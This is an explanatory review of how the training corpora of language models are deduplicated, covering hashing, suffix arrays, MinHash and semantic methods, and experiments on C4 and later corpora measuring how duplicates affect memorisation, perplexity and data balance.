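# Deduplicating the training data of language models: effects on memorisation, data balance and bias

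## What counts as a duplicate and how duplicates are removed

A language model is trained on a corpus, a very large body of text. Training uses passages from the corpus to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. A token is a word or part of a word. Corpora for current models contain trillions of tokens, and much of that text comes from Common Crawl, an archive that has collected public web pages since 2007 and publishes them as dated crawls, or snapshots.

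A great deal of text appears on the web more than once, and so it does in any corpus built from the web. Deduplication removes repeated material before training, leaving one copy or a chosen number of copies. An exact duplicate matches another text character for character or token for token. A near-duplicate matches except for small changes, and a semantic duplicate has largely the same content even if the wording differs. Most developers of large open corpora remove duplicates of some kind, but their methods differ considerably, and the choice of method affects both what a model reproduces word for word and which texts make up its training data.

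### Where the copies come from

Some copying is deliberate. Sites mirror one another, aggregators republish other people's pages, and newspapers print the same agency story. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two news items that differ only at the start, where one has the dateline "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". Licences and disclaimers recur because companies want the same legal wording everywhere.

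Templates produce many more duplicates. C4, a cleaned English extract from Common Crawl, contains flight advertisements that differ only in the months, the number of weekly flights and the place names. Another passage in C4, about downloading a wallpaper, occurs 40,340 times. In *K2-V2* (2025), which documents its open language model, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence examined groups of matching documents by size. The small groups were often versions of one page from different times, such as a staff list edited over the years. Groups of a thousand documents or more usually held generic template text, such as terms and conditions.

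Crawlers also return to the same pages year after year. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots. Removing exact copies left 41.4 billion.

### Why copies matter

Training lowers the model's average prediction error over the whole corpus. Suppose the distinct documents, all of similar length, have copy counts k1, k2, k3 and so on, and the model's error on each is e1, e2, e3. Training then lowers this average:

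(k1·e1 + k2·e2 + k3·e3 + …) / (k1 + k2 + k3 + …)

A document that appears k times in the training data counts about k times as much in training as one that appears once. The factor is approximate because a repeated passage causes smaller updates to the model once the model predicts it well.

The extra weight from duplicates can have three effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The best known is memorisation, a model's retention of specific training content. Researchers usually test for it by checking whether the model can reproduce a passage. Lee and colleagues measured roughly ten times less verbatim copying after removing duplicates from C4.

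Copies also affect the balance of the data, meaning its mix of topics, sources, languages and voices. A site that publishes one template a hundred thousand times takes up far more of the training than its distinct content would. Li and colleagues removed 72% of their filtered documents as near or semantic duplicates, and the entropy of the topic mix, a measure of how evenly documents spread over 26 broad topics, fell only from 4.428 to 4.417 bits. The mix therefore barely narrowed, but individual topics may still have gained or lost share, because entropy stays the same when topics swap shares.

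A trained model is biased if it treats groups of people differently, for instance by making more errors about one group than about another. Deduplication could change this bias if the copies it removes portray people differently from the texts it keeps, but it cannot add text that the crawl never collected. Lee and colleagues point out that common ways of gathering web text over-represent English speakers who publish on established forums, and that their own work addresses text that occurs too often, not text that is missing.

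### Exact copies: hashes and suffix arrays

The method that needs the least computation compares whole documents. A hash function turns each document into a short code, which is always the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. A program can therefore go through the corpus once, storing each new code and dropping any document whose code is already stored. To save memory, the K2 Team stored the codes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that always detects a stored code but occasionally flags a new one as already stored. The filter cut 48.83 billion entries to 40.21 billion, but a few unique documents were removed by mistake.

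Hashing whole documents misses near-copies, because changing one date gives a page a new code. It also misses paragraphs that recur inside otherwise different pages. To find repeated passages, Lee and colleagues used a suffix array, a data structure from 1993. For example, the suffixes of "banana", the endings that start at each letter, are "banana" (from position 1), "anana" (2), "nana" (3), "ana" (4), "na" (5) and "a" (6). In alphabetical order they are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana", and the list of their starting positions, 6 4 2 1 5 3, is the suffix array. Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so a program can find every repeat by comparing neighbours. Here "ana" is next to "anana", so the string "ana" starts at both position 4 and position 2.

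Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a corpus into one long sequence and built a suffix array, which lists the sequence's suffixes in alphabetical order. For C4, a 350 GB corpus, the array took up 1.5 TB and required about 1,000 processor-hours to build. Scanning it for neighbouring suffixes that began with the same long passage then took less than an hour. Wherever two documents shared a passage of at least 50 tokens, the program cut it out of one of them.

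Lee and colleagues chose the 50-token threshold by judgement. Matches shorter than 10 tokens are common in ordinary English, and when the researchers read through matches of 25 tokens they found no accidental ones, so they doubled that length for safety. The method therefore cannot detect duplicates in texts shorter than 50 tokens. In a corpus of single news sentences that they also processed, 90% of the entries were that short, and even exact copies of those entries would have stayed in. They also warn that removing repeated passages might delete the credit for a source, which often recurs across documents, and leave the content.

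### Near-duplicates: Jaccard similarity and MinHash

Jaccard similarity measures how much the text of two documents overlaps. To compute it, one cuts each document into overlapping runs of n words, called n-grams, and divides the number of n-grams that occur in both documents by the number that occur in at least one. For example, "The ferry leaves the island at nine every morning" and the same sentence with "ten" instead of "nine" each contain seven three-word n-grams. Four occur in both sentences and ten occur in at least one, so the similarity is 0.4.

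Small changes reduce similarity much less in long documents than in short ones. A 500-word page has 496 five-word runs, and changing one word alters five of them, so the page's similarity to the original falls to 0.98. Eleven scattered changes lower it to 0.80, and seventeen to 0.71. Similarity also depends on the length of the runs. The K2 Team used 13-word runs, with which four scattered changes lower the same page's similarity to 0.81 and five lower it to 0.76. A threshold of "80% similar" therefore allows different amounts of editing in pipelines that use different run lengths.

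Computing the Jaccard similarity of every pair of documents is infeasible, since even a tiny corpus of three million documents has 4.5 trillion pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997, replaces each document with a short signature. A hash function gives every n-gram a number that is in effect random, and MinHash keeps only the lowest number in each document. Among all the distinct n-grams in two documents, each is equally likely to have the lowest number. The documents keep the same number only if they share the n-gram with the lowest number, so the chance that they agree is exactly their Jaccard similarity. With 112 different hash functions, every document gets a signature of 112 numbers, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates how similar the documents are.

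Signatures make each comparison quick without making the comparisons any fewer. For that, the program cuts each signature into r bands of b numbers and puts documents with an identical band into the same bucket. Only documents that share a bucket become candidate duplicates. If two documents have similarity s, they agree on one number with probability s and on a whole band with probability s^b. They fail to agree on a given band with probability 1 − s^b, and on all r bands with probability (1 − s^b)^r. The probability that they share at least one band is

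1 − (1 − s^b)^r

The settings of b and r decide how sharply the procedure separates similar pairs from dissimilar ones. Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 numbers. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 bands of 8 for FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The formula gives these chances that a pair becomes a candidate:

| Similarity s | b = 20, r = 450 (C4 experiment) | b = 8, r = 14 (FineWeb) |
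|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 56% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 92% |

The two settings are nearly equally likely to flag a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.75, but they differ above and below that point. With 9,000 hashes per document, few pairs below 0.7 become candidates and almost all above 0.8 do. With 112, the program flags more pairs that are not very alike and misses more that are. Penedo and colleagues accepted these extra errors because 9,000 hashes per document take far more computation and storage.

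How a method treats candidate pairs matters even more than how likely a pair is to become a candidate. Lee and colleagues computed the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and rejected those that did not exceed 0.8. They also required an edit similarity above 0.8, which means that the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other is less than a fifth of the longer text's token count. Their settings flag 30% of pairs at s = 0.7 as candidates, but the Jaccard check rejects these pairs, so they only add computing time. Penedo and colleagues ran no such check for FineWeb. They counted any two texts that shared a band as duplicates, which includes more than half of all pairs at s = 0.7.

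The banding step also misses some true matches. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared every pair among three million Common Crawl documents, which took five days. A standard IBM pipeline took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates, defined as pairs with a similarity of at least 0.7. Both methods compared MinHash signatures, so the 92% doesn't account for any error in the signatures.

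Memory also limits how many documents a machine can deduplicate. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, found that a conventional table of bands uses about 6.5 KB per document, so roughly 150 million documents fill 900 GiB of memory. They moved the bands into sorted files on disk, and their company, Zyphra, now runs the system on more than 30 billion documents.

### Clusters and the choice of a survivor

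Each match links two documents, but a popular page can have many copies. The usual way to group them is to treat documents as points, draw a line between each matching pair, and call every connected group a duplicate cluster. In C4, Lee and colleagues found about 1.8 million clusters of two documents and 280 clusters of more than 5,000. The largest had 250,933 documents.

If documents A and B both match C, all three go in one cluster, even if A and B share no band. Long chains of slightly different pages can therefore link documents that few readers would call copies. Such chains are more likely when the matching curve is flat and there is no second check.

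The program usually keeps one document from each cluster. FineWeb's program picks it at random, while the K2 Team prefers curated sources to crawled pages and newer documents to older ones. The choice of rule can lower or raise the quality of what remains, as the FineWeb experiments with deduplication across snapshots showed. Some developers now keep a record of what they removed. In *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, each remaining document has a weight that grows with the size of its cluster, with a cap for very large clusters because these tend to be spam or boilerplate. Anyone who trains on the corpus can use the weights to restore some of the repetition.

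### Semantic duplicates

Word-based methods miss pages that have the same content but share too few n-grams. Li and colleagues found this with tax calculators for different jurisdictions and salary calculators for different states. These pages share a template, but the local values break up so many n-grams that MinHash does not link them. Some of these groups contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the most extreme case 99.96% were duplicates.

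Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, proposed the method that most later work on semantic deduplication builds on or argues with. It has four steps:

1. A trained model converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that places items with similar content close together. For text, Abbas and colleagues took the embedding from a small language model, OPT, at the last token of each document.
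2. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into k clusters, each around a centre. They used 11,000 clusters for C4 and 50,000 for a set of 440 million captioned images.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair, a measure of how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, and treats pairs above a threshold as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates it keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre and deletes the rest.

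Clustering makes the job feasible by cutting the number of comparisons for the image set from about 1.9 × 10^17 to about 4.6 × 10^12, but duplicates in different clusters are never compared. Which duplicate was kept made almost no difference to the image models, which scored between 66.7% and 66.9% on the same recognition test whether the item kept was the least central, the most central or chosen at random.

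Abbas and colleagues set the similarity threshold by hand for each data set to reach the size they wanted, so what counted as a duplicate depended on the target size. At tight thresholds, the pairs they found in C4 were mostly templates with a place name changed. At looser ones, the program also deleted advertisements for Nike shoes that shared a subject but no common template. Abbas and colleagues call these semantically redundant data, and removing them is closer to reducing the number of texts on a topic than to deleting copies.

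Even high similarity thresholds catch documents that are not copies. Li and colleagues grouped text pairs by cosine similarity and checked the matches against a benchmark labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Among pairs with a similarity between 0.99 and 1.00, 37.5% of the matches were false, rising to 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96 and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. They attribute the problem to specialist vocabulary, which gives technical documents high similarity scores even when their content differs.

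Their remedy is a points system. A neighbour with a similarity above 0.99 adds 8 points, a less similar one adds fewer, and a document is removed only when its total passes 10, so one close match is never enough. This lowered the false positive rate in the top band to 28%. The labels came from another language model, so these rates are rough. The direction of the result is still plausible, and it suggests that semantic deduplication removes more technical writing than its name implies.

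### One word for many operations

Readers therefore learn little about a corpus from the word "deduplicated" alone. Developers choose the unit to compare (line, passage or page), the similarity measure, the threshold, which copy to keep, and whether to search one snapshot or the whole collection. Penedo and colleagues list the methods used for earlier web corpora. OSCAR's developers removed repeated lines, and CC-100's removed repeated paragraphs. The Pile's developers ran MinHash on pages, while RefinedWeb's developers combined MinHash with the removal of exact passages. Dolma's developers used a Bloom filter to match addresses, documents and paragraphs. For speech, developers compare audio fingerprints, which are compact codes computed from the sound.

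Papers also differ on how the same corpus was deduplicated. According to Lee and colleagues, C4's original builders hashed paragraphs. Abbas and colleagues say they removed repeated three-sentence spans, and Penedo and colleagues say they deduplicated over three-line windows. Whichever description is right, many duplicates remained, including the wallpaper passage, which occurs 40,340 times.

Even careful methods differ in what they remove. Lee and colleagues ran both MinHash and a suffix array on C4, and 77% of the documents that MinHash removed also contained a 50-token passage that occurred elsewhere. The other 23% were near-duplicates without such a passage, so the suffix array alone would have missed them. An experiment on deduplication therefore measures the effect of one particular procedure, and another procedure may well give a different result on the same corpus.

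### How the steps fit together: Beam

Current pipelines run several of these operations in sequence, starting with those that need the least compute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the pipeline for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection. The web data began as 245 billion raw pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers. The first stage hashed the extracted text of each page and dropped exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. Classifiers then sorted these into mathematics, code, science and technology, other English, and other languages, and the remaining stages ran separately within each group.

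The second stage uses MinHash with bands to find candidate pairs quickly. In the third, the program counts the token insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate each pair, much as Lee and colleagues did. If a pair is close enough, the program deletes the lower-ranked document, with rank based on source, quality score and fixed rules for ties. None of the three stages compares embeddings, so the tax calculators that troubled Li and colleagues would probably stay in the data unless a later quality filter caught them.

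The team accepted some wrong deletions to make the pipeline fast and miss few duplicates. For very repetitive clusters and very long documents, the pipeline sometimes skipped the token-by-token check and relied on rank alone. When identical source code files occurred in several repositories, it kept the copy from the repository with the most stars and forks, which indicate popularity on GitHub.

Near-duplicate removal cut the four groups with reported figures, which exclude the other languages, from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. It removed 53% of general English, 52% of code, 42% of science and technology, and 36% of mathematics. Because mathematics pages had proportionally fewer copies, their share of tokens rose from 0.78% to 1.05%, an increase of about a third, before any quality filter was applied.

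Some developers deliberately repeat data after removing duplicates. Beam's final training mixture had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, and the model trained on 23.8 trillion, so each token appeared 1.7 times on average. Code was repeated 2.3 times and English web text 1.5 times, with better pages repeated more often. The K2 Team takes the same approach, explaining that after global deduplication, repetition is "a design choice, not an accident".

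## Retraining on the C4 web corpus without its duplicates

The claim that deduplication cuts memorisation about tenfold comes from an experiment with C4. Lee and colleagues, most of them at Google, first released the work in 2021 and published it in May 2022 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained the same language model on three versions of the corpus: C4 as its builders released it, C4 without near-duplicate documents, and C4 without repeated 50-token passages. They generated 100,000 texts from each model and counted how much of the output matched the training data word for word. Removing duplicates greatly reduced copying, though the size of the reduction depended on the prompt, the length of training and how often a text had occurred in the original corpus.

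### What repeats in C4

Google researchers built C4 to train T5, a family of language models. C4 has about 365 million documents and, by the count in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), 156 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues counted 177.3 billion because they used a vocabulary that splits words differently.

C4's builders had already removed some repetition. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced both T5 and C4, they kept only one copy of any three-sentence span that occurred more than once. This first-hand account settles the disagreement among later papers. The experiment's baseline was therefore a partly deduplicated corpus. The tenfold fall is the effect of a second, stricter round of removal, and a raw crawl might give a different figure.

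The three-sentence rule missed many duplicates. The most frequent passage that Lee and colleagues report is a 61-word text about wedding decoration, written in clumsy English ("make the people around you amazed"). It occurs 61,036 times in the training set and 61 times in the validation set, the held-out documents on which researchers test a model. The rule probably missed it because it has only two sentences. Any three-sentence span that contains the whole text also contains a neighbouring sentence, so no span repeats if the neighbours differ from page to page.

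Software produced much of the repeated text by filling in templates, as with the flight advertisements. Other templates were used for offers of parking near a named restaurant, invitations to compare the price of a procedure at a named hospital, and notices that a record had sold out. Some passages repeat inside otherwise different pages, including instructions for sending in goods for repair (5,900 copies), a pitch to home buyers (5,358) and a florist's description of get-well bouquets (479). All 4,883 pages in C4 from one website had near-duplicates. Sites like this tend to sell many similar products. A smaller part of the repeated text is ordinary prose, such as the biography of a self-help author, which occurs five times.

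The amount of repetition varies widely between corpora. Lee and colleagues marked 3.04% of C4's training documents as near-duplicates, compared with 13.63% of RealNews, a collection of news articles in which many sites carry the same story, and only 0.39% of English Wikipedia. The C4 result may therefore not carry over unchanged to a corpus with a different make-up.

### The three training sets

The program for finding near-duplicates marked 3.04% of documents, but the set used for training had 3.9% fewer documents than the original, 350.5 million instead of 364.9 million. Lee and colleagues do not explain the gap. It may come from their rule of deleting only the training copy of text that occurred in both the training and validation sets. The 14.4 million deleted documents averaged about 250 tokens, compared with 486 for the whole corpus, so the corpus lost only 2% of its tokens.

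Cutting repeated passages removed more than three times as many tokens as removing near-duplicates, but it removed no whole documents. A suffix array search found that 7.18% of C4's tokens were in a passage of at least 50 tokens that occurred elsewhere, and the final set was 6.7% smaller than the original. Some pages were left with gaps where a shared paragraph used to be.

Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and a design similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-2. Lee and colleagues trained each for about two epochs, or full passes over its data set, on sequences of up to 512 tokens. Training took about 131 hours on the original data set and about five hours less on the smaller set of documents.

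They trained only one model of this size on each version. They trained a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, three times per version with different random seeds, but they used those nine runs to judge the chance variation in perplexity and report no copying rates for them. A tenfold gap is very unlikely to be due to the random seed, though the much smaller differences between the two deduplicated models could be.

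### Copying without a prompt

For the main test, Lee and colleagues generated texts from each model without a prompt. They sampled each token from the 50 most likely ones, up to a length of 512 tokens. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that appears verbatim in the training data. The table gives the share of copied tokens in 100,000 texts.

| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
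|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| C4 without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| C4 without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

For the original model, 1.926% is an average of about ten copied tokens per full-length text. Each copied run has at least 50 tokens, so at most about one text in five can have contained one.

The figure of "ten times" fits the first epoch best. After that epoch, copying was 10 times lower in the model trained without near-duplicate documents than in the original model, and 14 times lower in the model trained without repeated passages. After the second epoch the factors were 6 and 9, because copying fell in the original model and rose in the other two. The rise might have occurred because, by then, the models had seen even the unique texts in the corpus twice. But chance may also have played a part, since the same models copied slightly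 less after the second epoch in most of the tests with prompts.

The original model copied mostly advertising. One copied passage came from a home-repair company's sales text that occurs 5,497 times in C4, and another from a description of holiday lodges that occurs 571 times. A few others occur only once or twice. Lee and colleagues judged much of the copied text fairly harmless, though they did not study this systematically.

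Other models also copied from their training data at such rates. In 25,000 published texts from GROVER, a model trained on RealNews, 1.38% of the tokens were in 50-token matches with the training data. For GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, the figure was more than 5%. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) also found that deduplication reduced copying, but it counted distinct training sequences in the output. The model trained without repeated passages produced about 20 times fewer of these than the original model.

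### Copying with a prompt

Because people usually give a language model something to continue, Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents from C4 and had them write the rest. Only some of these documents had duplicates in the training set. Some came from the validation set, so the models had not trained on those particular documents. The table shows the share of copied tokens after one epoch, by the same 50-token rule.

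| Source of the prompt | Original C4 | Without near-duplicate documents | Without repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training document with duplicates | 35.88% | 3.34% | 5.71% |
| Training document without duplicates | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.22% |
| Validation document with duplicates in training | 16.27% | 1.61% | 0.34% |
| Validation document without duplicates | 0.25% | 0.21% | 0.03% |

Almost all of the benefit came with prompts taken from the start of texts that C4 repeats. With these prompts, more than a third of the original model's output was copied, and deduplication cut this share by a factor of 6 to 11. When the prompt began a unique training document, removing near-duplicates did not change the rate of copying, and cutting repeated passages roughly halved a rate that was already low. Users would therefore notice a difference mainly when their prompt resembled a repeated page,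 such as a common template.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a model reproduced the rest of the document a prompt came from. They allowed small differences, counting a match when the edit similarity exceeded 0.8. With prompts from duplicated training documents, the original model produced a match more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models did so much less often, but still more often for duplicated documents than for unique ones. They suggested that stricter deduplication may be necessary to remove this tendency entirely.

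The token counts in both tables can miss copied text that has small changes. A model that reproduced a whole advertisement but changed one word in every 40 tokens would score zero. Lee and colleagues also used exact runs of 50 tokens to decide which passages to cut, so the test measures exactly the kind of repetition that this method removes. The second check allows for small edits, so this problem affects it less.

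### Effect on perplexity

Deleting data could make a model worse at predicting text. Lee and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The small models scored about the same on the full C4 validation set, and on its unique documents, whichever version of C4 they had trained on.

On validation documents with duplicates in the training set, the deduplicated models had clearly higher perplexity than the original model, and the model trained without repeated passages had the highest. This would be expected if the original model had partly memorised those texts. Overlap between training and test data can therefore make a model look better than it is. In C4, 4.6% of validation documents had a near-duplicate in the training set.

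Text from outside C4 gives a fairer comparison. Removing repeated passages from the training data lowered the large model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles by almost 3 points, while runs of the small model with different seeds varied by about 1 point. Across the test sets from outside C4, the models trained without near-duplicate documents consistently did best. The authors conclude that deduplication does not harm perplexity and sometimes improves it. For the large model, that conclusion rests on one training run per version of the dataset, and because perplexity is an average, it can hide a loss of particular facts.

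### The retest by copy count

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, examined the same three large models a year later to find out whether a model trained on deduplicated data would still memorise the texts that had been most frequent in the original C4. Four of the researchers had also worked on the original experiment.

Their test is more demanding than letting a model write freely. They give the model a sequence from the training data without its last 50 tokens, then always take the model's most likely next token. The sequence counts as extractable if the output matches those 50 tokens exactly. They group sequences by how often each occurs in the corpus, with 1,000 in each group, so that rare and very common texts both have enough examples.

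For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, the original model reproduced 3.6% on average, and the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2% (p < 10^-15). Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies, but not for those with more. Sequences with at least 408 copies were significantly easier to extract than those with any lower count.

These results seem to conflict with the tenfold fall, because a model writing freely copied mostly from repeated advertising, and the retest found no benefit for such text. The way of choosing tokens can account for much of the difference. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a passage a probability of 0.99. A program that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities then produces 50 correct ones in a row 61% of the time. At a probability of 0.95, the figure is 8%, about eight times lower. The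 correct token is still the most likely one at each step, so a program that always takes the most likely token reproduces the passage every time. Deduplication can therefore make a model much less likely to produce a passage by chance but leave it just as able to complete the passage from its beginning. Lee and colleagues also used prompts of only 32 tokens, while Carlini and colleagues used up to 450.

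In the same study, Carlini and colleagues compared Meta's OPT models, which were trained on deduplicated data, with the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on largely overlapping text. The OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the GPT-Neo model with 125 million. The training data also differed in other ways, so this is not strong support for deduplication. Carlini and colleagues say they cannot tell whether careful curation or the change in data caused the gap.

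### Why very common passages survived

Carlini and colleagues propose that deduplication was imperfect. Any method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes uses one definition of a duplicate and leaves in copies that don't fit it. If a method missed 5% of copies, about two would remain of a passage with 35 copies, about 20 of one with 408, and about 3,000 of the wedding text. The more often a text occurred, the more copies would remain, which would fit the pattern in the retest.

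The two methods miss different copies. Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents, so it misses a passage shared by pages that otherwise differ. Two 400-word pages that have only the 61-word wedding text in common share 57 of 735 five-word runs. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.08, and the program requires more than 0.8 to count them as near-duplicates, so both pages would stay in the corpus with the shared text. Similar templates can also fall just below the threshold. The program caught pairs of parking advertisements and hospital price comparisons with an edit similarity of almost exactly 0.8, and versions that differed slightly more would have stayed.

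Removing exact repeated passages misses templates with frequent small changes. If a flight advertisement changes the country, month or airport every dozen words, its versions share no run of 50 identical tokens, so the suffix array does not mark them, however many there are. The method should leave at most one exact copy of any passage of 50 tokens or more. If a model still reproduces a passage that had 408 copies before deduplication, the likely sources are altered versions and shorter fragments.

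Later evidence supports this explanation. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) shows near-duplicates that remained in the cleaned set of C4 documents. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested the mechanism more directly. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the model could complete exactly from the first. Then they deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that only partly overlapped with the sequences, this fell to about 1%. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the deletion experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the sequences without having seen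 them verbatim. All these percentages refer to sequences chosen because a model had already completed them, so they don't measure how common copying is in general.

Some of the high rate above 408 copies may reflect text that any competent model would guess, rather than surviving copies. Liu and colleagues found that some of the leftover sequences were predictable, such as counting patterns. Carlini and colleagues saw something similar in C4, where most of the sequences with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of blank space. In their tests on the Pile, GPT-2, their control, had trained on other data but still completed about 6% of the sequences. They describe no such control for the three C4 models.

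Current pipelines combine both methods, but they usually divide corpora much larger than C4 into parts first. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes exact hashing of whole documents, which left 12.7 billion documents, then MinHash with a Jaccard check in 32 separate parts, which left 9.8 billion, then suffix arrays in 56 parts, which left 9.7 billion. The single suffix array for C4, by contrast, could match passages anywhere in the corpus.

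Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, worked out what dividing the corpus does. If a program spreads the C copies of a passage at random over N parts, the chance that a given copy is alone in its part, and so escapes detection, is

(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

With the corpus in 56 parts, any given copy of a passage that occurs twice has a 98% chance of being missed. The chance falls to 85% for a passage with ten copies and to below 0.1% for one with 408. Dividing the corpus therefore leaves most rare repeats in place but catches the very common ones, provided the copies are identical. Altered templates are still missed, for the reasons above.

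### What Lee and colleagues left untested

Lee and colleagues state that they did not focus on which text deduplication removes, and they give no topic, source or dialect shares before and after. About 1.8 million of the near-duplicate clusters were pairs, and removing one document from each accounts for only about an eighth of the deleted documents, so most deletions came from clusters of three or more. When Wang and colleagues inspected repeated text in a current corpus, the most frequent passages were mostly templates, menus, licences and advertisements, while passages with few copies were more often ordinary paragraphs, quotations and different versions of a text. If C4 is similar, which is a guess, deduplication removed mostly boilerplate, and any loss of useful prose was concentrated in the small clusters.

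They also did not separate harmful from useful memorisation. A leaked phone number, a common phrase and a famous quotation all count the same in their tables. They did not test whether the deduplicated models did worse on tasks that depend on recall, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up. Nor did they measure how often passage cutting deleted the credit for a source, the risk they had warned of, or whether this made the models less able to name a source. They add that deduplication does not solve the problem of passwords or medical records in training data, where they should not appear even once.

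The experiment provides even less evidence about groups who write little on the public web, because deduplication cannot add their missing text. The experiment also covers only English. Lee and colleagues call duplication a source of bias, but they mean that training gives more weight to repeated examples. They did not test whether any of the three models treats one group of people differently from another.

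## How the number of copies changes what a model reproduces

The C4 experiment compared a corpus containing duplicates with deduplicated versions, so it cannot show how much each further copy adds to memorisation. Kandpal and colleagues studied this effect by counting the copies of passages already in web corpora and checking how often models reproduced each passage. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) chose texts, inserted a random number of copies of each into a corpus, and trained models on the result. Both studies found that memorisation rises steeply with the number of copies. Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies increases memorisation much more in a small corpus, in a large model, or late in training.

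### Natural copies

Kandpal and colleagues investigated why a known attack on language models works. The attacker generates a large amount of text with a model and picks out the parts that look like training data. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier team recovered about 600 passages from OpenAI's GPT-2 this way.

Kandpal and colleagues used a suffix array to count how many times each run of 100 characters, about the length of a short sentence, occurs in a model's training data. They then had the model write freely, counted how often each run turned up, and scaled the counts to an output as large as the training data. On this scale, a model that drew passages at random from its training data would write a passage with 10 copies 10 times on average. Three of the five models, with 117 million, 345 million and 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on OpenWebText, a 39 GB collection of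 web pages. The other two were C4 models from Lee and colleagues.

In every model, a passage's frequency in the output rose faster than its number of copies in the training data. On average, a passage with 10 copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the relation between those two points is a power law, doubling the number of copies makes a passage appear eight times as often. The models still fell far short of the yardstick, and passages with a single copy hardly ever appeared.

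Kandpal and colleagues had expected a text that is twice as common in the training data to appear twice as often in the model's output. The actual rise was steeper, and they left its cause open. The compounding of token probabilities, which is also relevant to the C4 retest, may explain part of it. A run of 100 characters has about 25 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.70 after seeing one copy and 0.92 after seeing ten, its chance of writing the whole run rises from about 1 in 7,500 to about 1 in 8, a more than 900-fold increase. These probabilities are invented, but they show that compounding could produce a rise of this size.

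The curve stayed steep under several changes to the set-up. Longer runs of text gave fewer matches but a curve of nearly the same shape. The 345-million-parameter model copied more than the 117-million one at every copy count, although their training was almost identical. Doubling the number of epochs increased the amount copied about threefold at every copy count.

How much a model copied also depended on the sampling method, the rule for picking each next token from the model's probabilities. A program can sample from all tokens, from only the k most likely (top-k sampling), or at a lower "temperature", which shifts probability towards the likely tokens. The model copied more training text when the method favoured likely tokens more strongly. A developer can therefore change how much a model copies without retraining it. Under every method, the model rarely reproduced passages that had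 few copies in the training data.

Much larger models also tend to reproduce repeated text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, generated 10,000 texts in each of several settings from three open models and searched for each one in the full training corpus. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reproduced more training text without any prompt than when it continued the first 50 tokens of real training documents (0.025 against 0.009 on a measure of near-verbatim overlap). Most of what the models copied without a prompt was duplicated licences, code and templates, so a good deal of repetition had survived in OLMo 3's training data despite three rounds of deduplication. The models copied far less when prompted with ordinary sentences.

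When the prompt is the start of a training passage, by contrast, each extra copy adds less to the chance of reproduction than the one before. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models on passages with between 2 and 900 copies and found that the share the models could complete rose in proportion to the logarithm of the copy count, gaining about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. Their models always took the most likely token, which, as in the C4 retest, can lead a model to complete a passage that it would rarely write when sampling at random.

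### Telling copied text from new text

The attacker's second step is to recognise which parts of the output come from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for this. Each divides a measure of how hard a text is in general by the model's perplexity on that text, because a model that finds a text far easier than expected has probably seen it before. The three measures were the perplexity of a second model, a small GPT-2; the size of the text after compression with the program zlib; and the model's own perplexity on the text in lower case.

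AUROC measures how well each of the three scores detects copied passages. It is the probability that a randomly chosen copied passage scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. The highest AUROC was 0.90 for passages with many copies in the training data, but all three scores were close to chance for passages with one copy.

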